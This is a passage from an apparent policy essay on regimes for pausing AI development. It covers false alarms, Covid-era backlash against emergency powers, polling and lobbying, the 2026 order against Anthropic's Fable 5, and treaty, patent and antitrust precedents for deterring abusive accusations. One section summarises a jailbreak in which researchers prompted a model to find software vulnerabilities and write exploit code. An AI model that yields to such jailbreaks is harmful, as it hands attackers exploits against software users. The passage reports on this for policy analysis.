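Better evidence would come from changing one factor at a time. In the earlier example, four 14-day pauses cost a developer the same $560 million as one 56-day pause, so if the four short pauses led to more evasion, repetition would matter apart from cost. If violations fell sharply after resident inspectors arrived, while the number of pauses stayed the same, detection would be the more important factor. Researchers could test the effect of fair process by comparing developers with similar numbers of false alarms, only some of whom had received a full explanation and a chance to appeal.

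To measure evasion, an authority would need random inspections, along with records of how many tests developers ran and when they started large training runs. Counting the developers it caught wouldn't be enough, because better detection would raise that number even if evasion fell. Even with inspections and records, clear results could take years because there are so few frontier developers.

AI companies could study a smaller version of the question sooner. OpenAI's 30-minute rule can stop individual activities inside the company, so OpenAI's records might show whether teams run fewer tests or report fewer problems after several false alarms. OpenAI could compare each team with its own earlier behaviour rather than with other teams, because the teams that the rule stops most often may also be doing the riskiest work.

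## Whether repeated pauses turn politics against the regime

A developer that can't evade the pauses can still try to persuade politicians to weaken or abolish the regime. Voters may support that if they think the pauses are costing them money or depriving them of services.

The costs of a pause are easier to see than its benefits. Within days, a company can name the product it has delayed and the customers who are waiting for it, but nobody can identify the people a successful pause saved, because they were never harmed. The authority may also go through several pauses without finding a real danger. In the earlier example, where 15.5% of the test's flags are right, four independent pauses in a row have a 51% chance of all being false alarms.

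Opponents also know when each renewal is due and can prepare for it, and they need to block only one to end the power.

### How US states cut emergency powers after Covid

The best-documented example is the Covid emergency orders in the United States. All 50 governors declared a state of emergency in spring 2020, which let them close businesses, order people to stay at home and limit gatherings, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2021). As the pandemic continued, governors renewed their declarations, and legislators began trying to limit governors' emergency powers.

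The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), at Temple University, counted 21 states where new limits on state officials' emergency powers were in effect by May 20, 2022. Seventeen of them limited both the governor and state health officials, and 14 of those 17 also limited local officials. The Center had already counted 19 states by November 2021, so most of the change came quickly.

States limited public health powers in several ways. Utah capped the length of emergency orders, North Dakota required elected officials to approve some decisions by health officers, and Tennessee barred the governor and health officials from requiring Covid vaccination. Other states let the legislature end an emergency order. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a broader Kaiser Health News analysis, which covered laws against mask and vaccine mandates, found that at least 26 states had reduced public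 health powers.

In Pennsylvania, a dispute over renewing an emergency declaration became a dispute over the emergency power itself. The Democratic governor, Tom Wolf, declared an emergency in March 2020 and renewed it every 90 days. The Republican-controlled legislature passed a resolution to end it, but Wolf vetoed it that July, and an override required a two-thirds majority. As Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Question 1, Legislative Resolution to Extend or Terminate Emergency Declaration Amendment* explains, constitutional amendments don't need the governor's signature, so the legislature put two amendments to the voters.

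Pennsylvania voters approved both amendments in May 2021, after about four renewals of the Covid declaration. One lets a simple majority of legislators end a declaration at any time. The other cut the length of a declaration from 90 days to 21 and gave the power to extend it to the legislature instead of the governor. The second passed by 51.97% to 48.03%, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Emergency Declarations Amendment (2021)*. About a quarter of registered voters took part, so the support of roughly 13% of registered voters was enough to change the constitution. In June, the legislature used its new power to end the Covid declaration. WHYY's *Legislature votes to immediately end Pa.'s coronavirus disaster declaration* reports that the votes were almost entirely along party lines.

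Covid was a real danger, so this backlash didn't depend on false alarms. A pause authority with perfect tests could face the same reaction if its pauses were long and expensive. The backlash can also weaken the response to other dangers. Pennsylvania's 21-day limit applies to future disasters of every kind, and a limit that politicians imposed after a few unnecessary AI pauses would also apply to necessary ones.

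But repeated renewals didn't always lead to new limits. The other 29 states had also declared emergencies and had passed none by May 2022. Even in the 21 states with new limits, governors could still declare an emergency. The states also differed in how strict their orders were, so we can't tell from the count how much of the anger was about repeated renewals and how much was about closed shops and churches.

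Party politics explains some of the difference. Pew describes the arguments as especially bitter where a Democratic governor faced a Republican legislature, as in Pennsylvania. Yet of the 14 states that LawAtlas (2022) lists as limiting governors, state health officials and local officials, 12 had Republican governors. Some of those governors supported the limits, but the pattern suggests that a pause authority can't rely on having its own party in power.

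### Fatigue and organised opposition

People can tire of following a rule without wanting to abolish the power to impose it. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* defines pandemic fatigue as a gradual weariness with recommended precautions and a loss of motivation to follow them. In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those with more fatigue reported taking fewer precautions.

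Compliance with pandemic precautions didn't collapse overall. Petherick and colleagues (2021) pooled survey data from 14 countries and found that, as 2020 went on, people kept their distance less but wore masks more. Wearing a mask is less of a burden than staying away from friends, so how burdensome a precaution is seems to matter as well as how long it lasts. In the Netherlands, a study of 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022 found that adherence stayed mostly stable, while support for the rules rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy (*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*).

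*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced public acceptance much more than making it more extensive did. If people judged AI pauses the same way, repeatedly renewing one company's pause might lose more support than briefly pausing several companies.

It takes far fewer people to organise opposition than to create widespread fatigue. In Pennsylvania, two conservative groups, Americans for Prosperity and the Commonwealth Foundation, spent about $150,000 supporting the amendments to limit the governor's emergency powers, according to Ballotpedia, and legislators did most of the other work. Some voters may have been tired of restrictions, but others may have followed every rule and still thought a governor shouldn't be able to extend an emergency alone.

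For AI, organised opposition is a larger threat to the regime than public fatigue. A pause in training requires no daily precautions that the public could tire of. But the developers, investors and customers who lose money have a reason to organise after the first pause.

### American politics and AI in 2026

President Trump opposed slowing AI development before any pause regime existed, so false alarms from one cannot explain his opposition. In mid-September, two days after Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had backed a slowdown, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies called the safety fears overblown or self-serving. Trump's main reason, however, was competition with China.

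Trump still opposed general rules on November 19, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of superintelligence (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). Yet his administration had issued the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, so this opposition didn't stop it from acting against a particular model.

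The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In October, a new federal task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On December 3, administration officials met with six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these steps requires a company to pause, though an auditor's findings could one day provide evidence for one.

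Company heads and the employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* were also increasingly pressing for stricter oversight. Some states had already passed AI safety laws. California's 2025 law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives nobody the power to order a pause.

The industry spent heavily to influence the midterm elections on November 3. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates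 in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies.

The side that spent more didn't always win individual races. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Leading the Future then spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

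*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped in some races by anger over data centres. Some Democrats took the result as a mandate to regulate the industry. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Senator Ed Markey promises the companies a large number of subpoenas. But people who vote against a noisy data centre don't necessarily support pausing AI training, and Trump could veto any law that created a pause authority. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him, the same obstacle that Pennsylvania's legislators faced with Wolf's veto.

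### What Americans tell pollsters about a pause

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but support for a pause depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 47% of respondents wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that its safety could be assessed, and 30% wanted to pause it until then (El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

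Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the present pace, in a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The answers were:

| Poll | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
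|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending September 20 | 1,277 US adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | National | Should development of powerful AI pause, slow, continue at its current pace or speed up? | Pause 30%, slow 47%, current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| AP-NORC, released October 8 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

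A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but many wanted to slow it down (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

Support for a pause was higher in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. Many people who support a pause may therefore be just as happy with regulation, which would help explain why the share was much lower when Quinnipiac made respondents choose.

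Voters may like Toner's idea of tying pauses to safety standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group, voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards. An authority could present a pause as the consequence of failing such a standard, though voters might like the standard more than its enforcement.

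OpenAI's halts don't seem to have turned the public against slowing down. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That change is small enough to be sampling error, and few voters lost anything when OpenAI paused. The polls ask about slowing or pausing in general, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a third false alarm that delayed a product they used.

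### Would AI pauses provoke the same backlash as Covid orders?

A popular revolt like the one in Pennsylvania seems less likely with AI pauses, because Covid orders affected almost everyone, while a pause in training would directly restrict a few companies. Most voters could keep using existing AI models and might not notice a two-week pause. They also have little sympathy for the companies, as 74% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

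A pause on use would give many more people a reason to complain if it took away a model that hospitals, schools or small businesses relied on. A long pause in training could also affect workers and shareholders well beyond the developers, especially if companies cancelled data centres. Some voters would welcome the cancellations, but construction workers and towns expecting tax revenue might not.

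AI companies also have much more money than the groups that campaigned in Pennsylvania. Leading the Future spent about 360 times as much on the midterms as the $150,000 those groups spent. The election suggests that spending can't easily make an unpopular industry popular, and the backlash had led the super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to change tactics before polling day (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). But a company doesn't need to win over the public if it can persuade the president or a few officials. Business Standard credits Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, with an outsized role in shaping the White House's approach to AI and China.

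An international regime would be especially vulnerable to industry lobbying. Pennsylvania's opponents had to win over a legislature and then the voters, while a pause regime might fail because one powerful government stopped enforcing it. An industry that lobbied that government could then do more damage than millions of annoyed voters.

However, the companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic has backed Public First, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future. A developer that already pauses voluntarily may support a rule that makes its competitors pause too. That support would probably weaken if false alarms repeatedly stopped one company but not its rivals.

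Support also remains bipartisan. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If Democrats made pauses part of their campaign against the technology industry and Trump's allies made opposition to pauses a test of loyalty, each renewal could become a party-line fight, as happened in Pennsylvania.

### How many pauses could a regime survive?

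The Covid record gives a very rough idea of the risk from each renewal. About 26 months passed between the first declarations and the May 2022 count, long enough for eight renewals at Pennsylvania's 90-day interval. If every state had renewed that often, a 7% risk of new limits at each renewal would roughly account for the 21 states that imposed them.

The equivalent risk for AI pauses could be much lower or higher. If it is the same for every pause, the chance that a regime keeps its full powers through n pauses is (1 − h)^n, where h is the risk from each one. The table shows when the regime becomes more likely than not to have lost some of its powers:

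| Risk from each pause | Number of pauses | Time at four pauses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | Almost 9 years |
| 7% | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 15% | 5 | 15 months |
| 30% | 2 | 6 months |

These are not forecasts. Many governors renewed their emergencies at different intervals or ended them early, and limiting a power is less serious than abolishing it. The risk will also vary from pause to pause. One pause that shut down a widely used model could do more political damage than ten short pauses in training, while a serious AI attack could make the next pause popular.

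How many pauses the regime can survive depends on public opinion and government support. With public opinion as it was in late 2026, a regime that briefly paused training a few times a year could probably survive several false alarms if the governments behind it wanted it to work. If the US government remained as hostile as Trump was that autumn, the regime might not survive its first pause of a leading American company.

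## Using repeated pauses against rivals

A hostile government might prefer to use a pause regime rather than abolish it. If weak evidence is enough to stop a company's work, a rival with weak evidence can stop that work, and do so again a few months later.

Suppose a company spends $1 million testing a competitor's model and writing up a suspicion. A 14-day pause would cost the competitor $140 million, as in the earlier example, and the accuser expects to gain $20 million of business from the delay. If the authority acts on half of such reports, the accuser gains an average of $10 million for each $1 million it spends. It loses money only if the authority acts on fewer than one report in 20. These figures are made up, but the accuser's costs will usually be far smaller than the target's.

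A competitor can raise a false alarm about a rival without inventing anything. It can keep testing the rival's harmless models until one is flagged (a 72% chance within twelve tests, in the earlier example) and then report only that result.

This makes malice hard to detect afterwards. Suppose one accuser in ten is malicious and reports only harmless models, while honest accusers are right 15.5% of the time, like the test in the earlier example. After one false alarm, the chance that the accuser is malicious rises from 10% to 11.6%, and after five consecutive false alarms it is only about 21%.

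Fines are a clumsy remedy for the same reason. The accuser above expects a net gain of $9 million, so if investigators can prove malice in only 5% of cases, the fine must exceed $180 million to deter such accusations. If they also wrongly convict 1% of honest accusers, an honest researcher faces an expected fine of $1.8 million for sending in a report that earns nothing, and many would keep quiet.

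How an authority can guard against abuse depends on who makes the accusation. A state that wants to slow a rival can claim that its evidence is secret, and no court can force it to hand that evidence over. It may even accept a pause on its own companies if the rival would lose more. A company can usually only supply evidence against a competitor, and officials then decide whether to act. A government in dispute with a company both makes the accusation and rules on it. In June 2026, the US order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led people to suspect both a competitor and a government of such abuse.

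### The order against Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government hadn't objected.

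Three days after the launch, on Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The order did not stop training.

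Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented. The Commerce Department had told companies in three published opinions that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order.

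The evidence was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

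Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so the government might not have accepted her as a neutral reviewer.

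Anthropic's main objection was that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It doubts that any developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so somebody will always find a narrow one. This is a strong objection to using a narrow jailbreak as evidence of danger, because if testers can find one in every model, finding one doesn't help identify which models are dangerous. In the earlier example, the chance of danger would stay at 2%, below the 5% threshold for a pause.

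An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level of danger. A bypass might well matter more when a model's safeguards restrict stronger abilities. But according to Anthropic, the Amazon report didn't expose any of those abilities. If officials thought the model's underlying capability made it too dangerous, they had reason to object before June 9, and they already knew about the launch by then.

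### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

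Anthropic also trained a new automated filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

It is unclear whether the order was a false alarm. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, which could mean Anthropic had fixed a real danger. But Anthropic's tests suggest the jailbreak was never dangerous. The company also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but the government hasn't released a review that would settle the question.

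Lutnick's power to reimpose the controls could be abused. The reported conditions don't require new evidence of danger or set a date when his power expires. Anthropic therefore has a reason to avoid angering the administration, even over matters unrelated to the safety of the models.

### What Amazon did and what it stood to gain

Amazon researchers did supply the finding. The best evidence is Anthropic's own June 30 account, which it published after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government for two weeks.

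How the finding reached officials is less certain. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon told Anthropic first. Two sources familiar with Amazon told them that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak during a scheduled call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that all the leading models worried him. Axios reported that Amazon called officials to share the findings and that at least five other companies also called. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon may have been responding to a request rather than making an accusation. Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic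 AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

Amazon had a lot to lose if Anthropic suffered. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. But TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* points out that Amazon also has competing AI products and stakes in rival firms.

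These interests make a deliberate attempt to harm Anthropic look unlikely, though they don't rule one out. Amazon also had an innocent reason to speak up, since hackers might use such a model against its cloud customers. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in the following days the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. These measures were separate from the Fable 5 order, but the lawsuits over them show how hard it is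 to establish a government's motive.

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three measures against the company. A few days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security.

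On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

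Two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive in the same dispute, after months of argument. An AI authority that had to judge an accuser's motive within days would probably do no better. This favours rules that apply whatever the motive, such as caps, cooling-off periods or requirements for stronger evidence each time.

There are also reasons to be suspicious of the Fable 5 order. The government set a very short deadline, gave few details and acted on thin evidence against a company it was already fighting. But it had other grounds for concern. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. That suggests the worry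 was sincere, but also that some officials wanted controls before they had the evidence they later cited.

The government also restricted OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. This was a request rather than a 90-minute ultimatum like the one Anthropic received. Nobody has shown that either Amazon or the government abused the process.

Foreign users lost access even though no one had accused most of them of anything. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to rely less on American AI. A state could use such a halt to pressure other countries, including its allies, without claiming that those countries' AI projects were dangerous.

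### Do pauses protect the leading companies?

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, claims that calls to slow AI down protect the leading firms. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

If every developer stopped training at once, the leader would keep its position and go on selling its existing models, while its challengers would have to wait for the chance to catch up. Safety requirements can also be harder on small companies. To help resolve the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing, which a small developer might struggle to match. It also began to draft an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a jailbreak is, but named no small developer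 among its partners.

One reply is Alexander's point that some of these warnings are older than the companies. Another is that a provisional pause tends to stop the leader, because the most capable model is the most likely to set off a test. Fable 5's competitors stayed on sale while it was offline. OpenAI's halts are also hard to explain as a way to protect its lead, since its rivals could keep training. The halts might have protected OpenAI from lawsuits or stricter regulation after the attack on Hugging Face, but that isn't the advantage Burry has in mind.

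Burry's claim is therefore more plausible for a general freeze than for a pause on one model. An authority could weaken the claim further by letting smaller developers keep working below the capability level that caused concern, but a developer close behind the leader would still have to stop.

### Treaty rules against abusive inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has had to guard against malicious accusations between states. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the accused can't refuse it. The treaty requires members to refrain from unfounded requests. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

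Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, those votes must come from the other 39 members, so a powerful country with nine loyal allies there could push through even a baseless request. The Council reviews each inspection afterwards, and if it finds abuse, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

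No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the Council has never had to use these rules. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating the convention, but it did not request an inspection of any of them. An accuser may fear that it will have to reveal its intelligence sources, or that an inspection that finds nothing will look like an acquittal. The rules may have deterred abuse, but some serious suspicions have also gone without an inspection. The 12-hour vote is probably not the reason, because an honest accuser would rarely lose it.

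A malicious accuser would gain little from a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more, and that state can cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI pause harms its target much more, so the lack of abuse under this treaty is weak evidence that rivals wouldn't abuse pauses.

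The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty puts the burden on the accuser instead. An inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve, and they must decide within 96 hours. This rule would stop more of the abusive requests, but also more of the honest ones, because 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining, and a country under justified suspicion might find that many governments unwilling to offend it.

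The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty includes penalties for misusing inspection requests. If its Executive Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to penalize the country that made the request. It can charge that country for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and sit on the Council. But the treaty isn't in force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it needs haven't ratified it, so there is no record of whether these penalties would deter anyone.

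In an AI regime, charging a country for preparations would be a weak deterrent, since an investigation might cost thousands of times less than the pause. Suspending its right to request pauses would be a stronger deterrent but also risky, because a country that had lied before might later find a real danger. The regime could still let a suspended country pass its evidence to another member, which would have to check it and risk its own reputation by making the request.

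The 96-hour wait would be acceptable for a suspicion about a model still in early training, but not for a model that was attacking other computers. In emergencies, the authority could stop the work at once and hold the vote within four days. An abusive request would then stop the target's work for up to four days instead of two weeks.

### Repeat challenges to patents

US patent law has dealt with repeated challenges from the same company. A company can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel a competitor's patent by arguing that the invention wasn't new or was obvious. In *General Plastic v. Canon* (2017), a company's first petitions failed, and it filed more against the same patents. The office's appeal board refused to hear the new petitions and set out seven factors for deciding whether to hear repeat petitions.

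The board asks whether the same petitioner has already challenged the same parts of the patent, and whether it knew, or should have known, about its new evidence when it filed the first challenge. It also asks whether the petitioner had seen the owner's defence or the board's earlier decision before filing again, how long it had held the new evidence by then, and whether it can explain the delay. Finally, the board considers its own limited resources and its duty to finish a review within a year.

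The board can apply these factors without proving malice. They remove the advantage of holding evidence back for a second petition or using the first ruling to write a better one. An AI authority could also ask whether an accuser already had a test result when it requested the previous pause. If it did, and the authority can see no good reason for the delay, the accuser was probably saving the result for later or didn't take it seriously.

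In 2019, the board extended the rule to a petitioner with close ties to an earlier one. It refused to hear a petition from the games company Valve, filed after one by HTC had failed. The two companies were co-defendants in a lawsuit over an HTC headset that used Valve's technology. An AI authority would need a similar rule, or allied companies could take turns accusing the same rival.

Repeat petitions became rare after *General Plastic*, according to the patent office's counts. Some companies filed several petitions at the same time instead, and in 2019 the office told them to rank those petitions and explain why they needed more than one. Nobody knows how many of the repeat petitions that companies stopped filing were abusive and how many would have succeeded.

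The factors have since become part of a stricter policy. In 2025, the office's director took over deciding which petitions to hear and gave many more reasons for refusing them. That October, the office proposed refusing most challenges to patent claims that had already survived an earlier challenge, which would block many honest petitioners along with the abusive ones.

Ignoring a dangerous AI model could do much more harm than the financial loss from keeping a bad patent, so an authority shouldn't throw out good evidence because an accuser held it back. It could judge the danger on the evidence and use the factors to decide whether to penalise the accuser.

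### US law on baseless filings

American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government to act against a competitor, even if they do it to gain an advantage. The protection doesn't cover sham requests. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), trucking companies were accused of opposing their rivals' licence applications regardless of merit. The Supreme Court held that a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims could amount to an abuse of the process.

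In 1993, the US Supreme Court made it hard to challenge a single lawsuit as a sham. The suit must be so weak that no reasonable litigant could expect to win it, and the company must have meant to hurt its competitor through the litigation process itself. For a series of filings, some appeals courts ask instead whether the company had a policy of filing without regard to the merits. In a 1994 case, unions had won 15 of 29 suits, which was enough to defeat the claim of a sham. In 2013, another court allowed a sham claim based on 14 legal challenges to proceed, because nearly all of them had failed or been withdrawn. The courts don't all agree on how a long series changes the 1993 test.

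Judging accusers by how many of their alarms prove right would be unfair to honest ones. An accuser whose alarms are right 15.5% of the time has about a 34% chance of being right no more than once in 14 alarms. The authority should therefore compare the accuser's record with the probabilities the accuser gave. One correct alarm in 14 is an ordinary result for someone who claimed a 15% chance of danger each time, but it would discredit someone who had claimed 60%.

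A company that wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses, or $420 million for a pause that cost it $140 million. If the accuser in the earlier example had a 5% chance of losing such a case, its expected cost would be $21 million, more than twice what it hoped to gain. That could deter a company with a policy of making baseless reports. It wouldn't deter a company that tested only its competitors and reported real flaws, because those reports wouldn't be baseless. The 5% figure may be too high, because these cases are slow and expensive and companies have won few of them.

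Antitrust law also offers little protection against governments. It doesn't apply to the US government, and foreign states are usually immune when they act as governments rather than businesses.

Making the accuser put up money in advance would be a cheaper safeguard. When a company asks a US federal court for a temporary order to stop a competitor's activity, the court normally requires a deposit or guarantee to cover the competitor's losses if the order turns out to be wrongful. The competitor doesn't have to prove malice to claim the money. For AI pauses, the sum would have to be small or zero for independent researchers, who could never guarantee $140 million, and larger for companies that compete with the target. The court rule exempts the US government, so it wouldn't have made officials more careful about the order against Fable 5.

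## Caps on renewals and cooling-off periods

An authority that can't tell a malicious accuser from an honest one can still reduce the damage by capping how long, or how often, it may pause the same target. The drafters of a cap have to decide what counts toward it and what it applies to, and most of the options leave a way to evade it.

### What a cap counts and what it attaches to

A cap on the total number of days paused limits the cost most directly. At the earlier illustrative cost of $10 million a day, a cap of 30 days a year limits a developer's loss to $300 million a year. A cap on renewals limits the cost only if the length of each renewal is also fixed. Otherwise the authority could order a 14-day pause and renew it once, for six months. A cap on the number of pauses gives the authority a reason to make each one long. It would also have to exclude very small halts, because staff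 applying something like OpenAI's 30-minute rule might stop single activities several times a month and use up a yearly allowance of three by February.

If the cap applies to each training run, a new run brings a new allowance of pauses, so a developer whose current run can't be paused again has a reason to extend it instead of starting another. If the cap applies to the developer, false alarms about a small experimental model could use up the allowance and protect the company's largest model from pauses for the rest of the year. A cap for a whole country would extend that protection to companies that had never been paused, and a government could arrange weak alarms about an unimportant project to shield an important one.

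A cap that applies to each body of evidence avoids these problems, because a pause over one suspicion leaves the authority free to act on another. But somebody then has to decide whether a suspicion is really new. The US Supreme Court faced that question in a case about the stock market.

### SEC v. Sloan

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days". For decades it applied the ten-day limit to each order and issued another order when the first expired.

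The U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978) concerned trading in the shares of a company called Canadian Javelin. The SEC suspended trading in November 1973, apparently because of misleading press releases, and kept the suspension going until January 1975. Three months after trading resumed, the SEC suspended it again because Canadian police were investigating manipulation of the share price. This time it issued 37 orders in a row, which stopped trading until May 1976.

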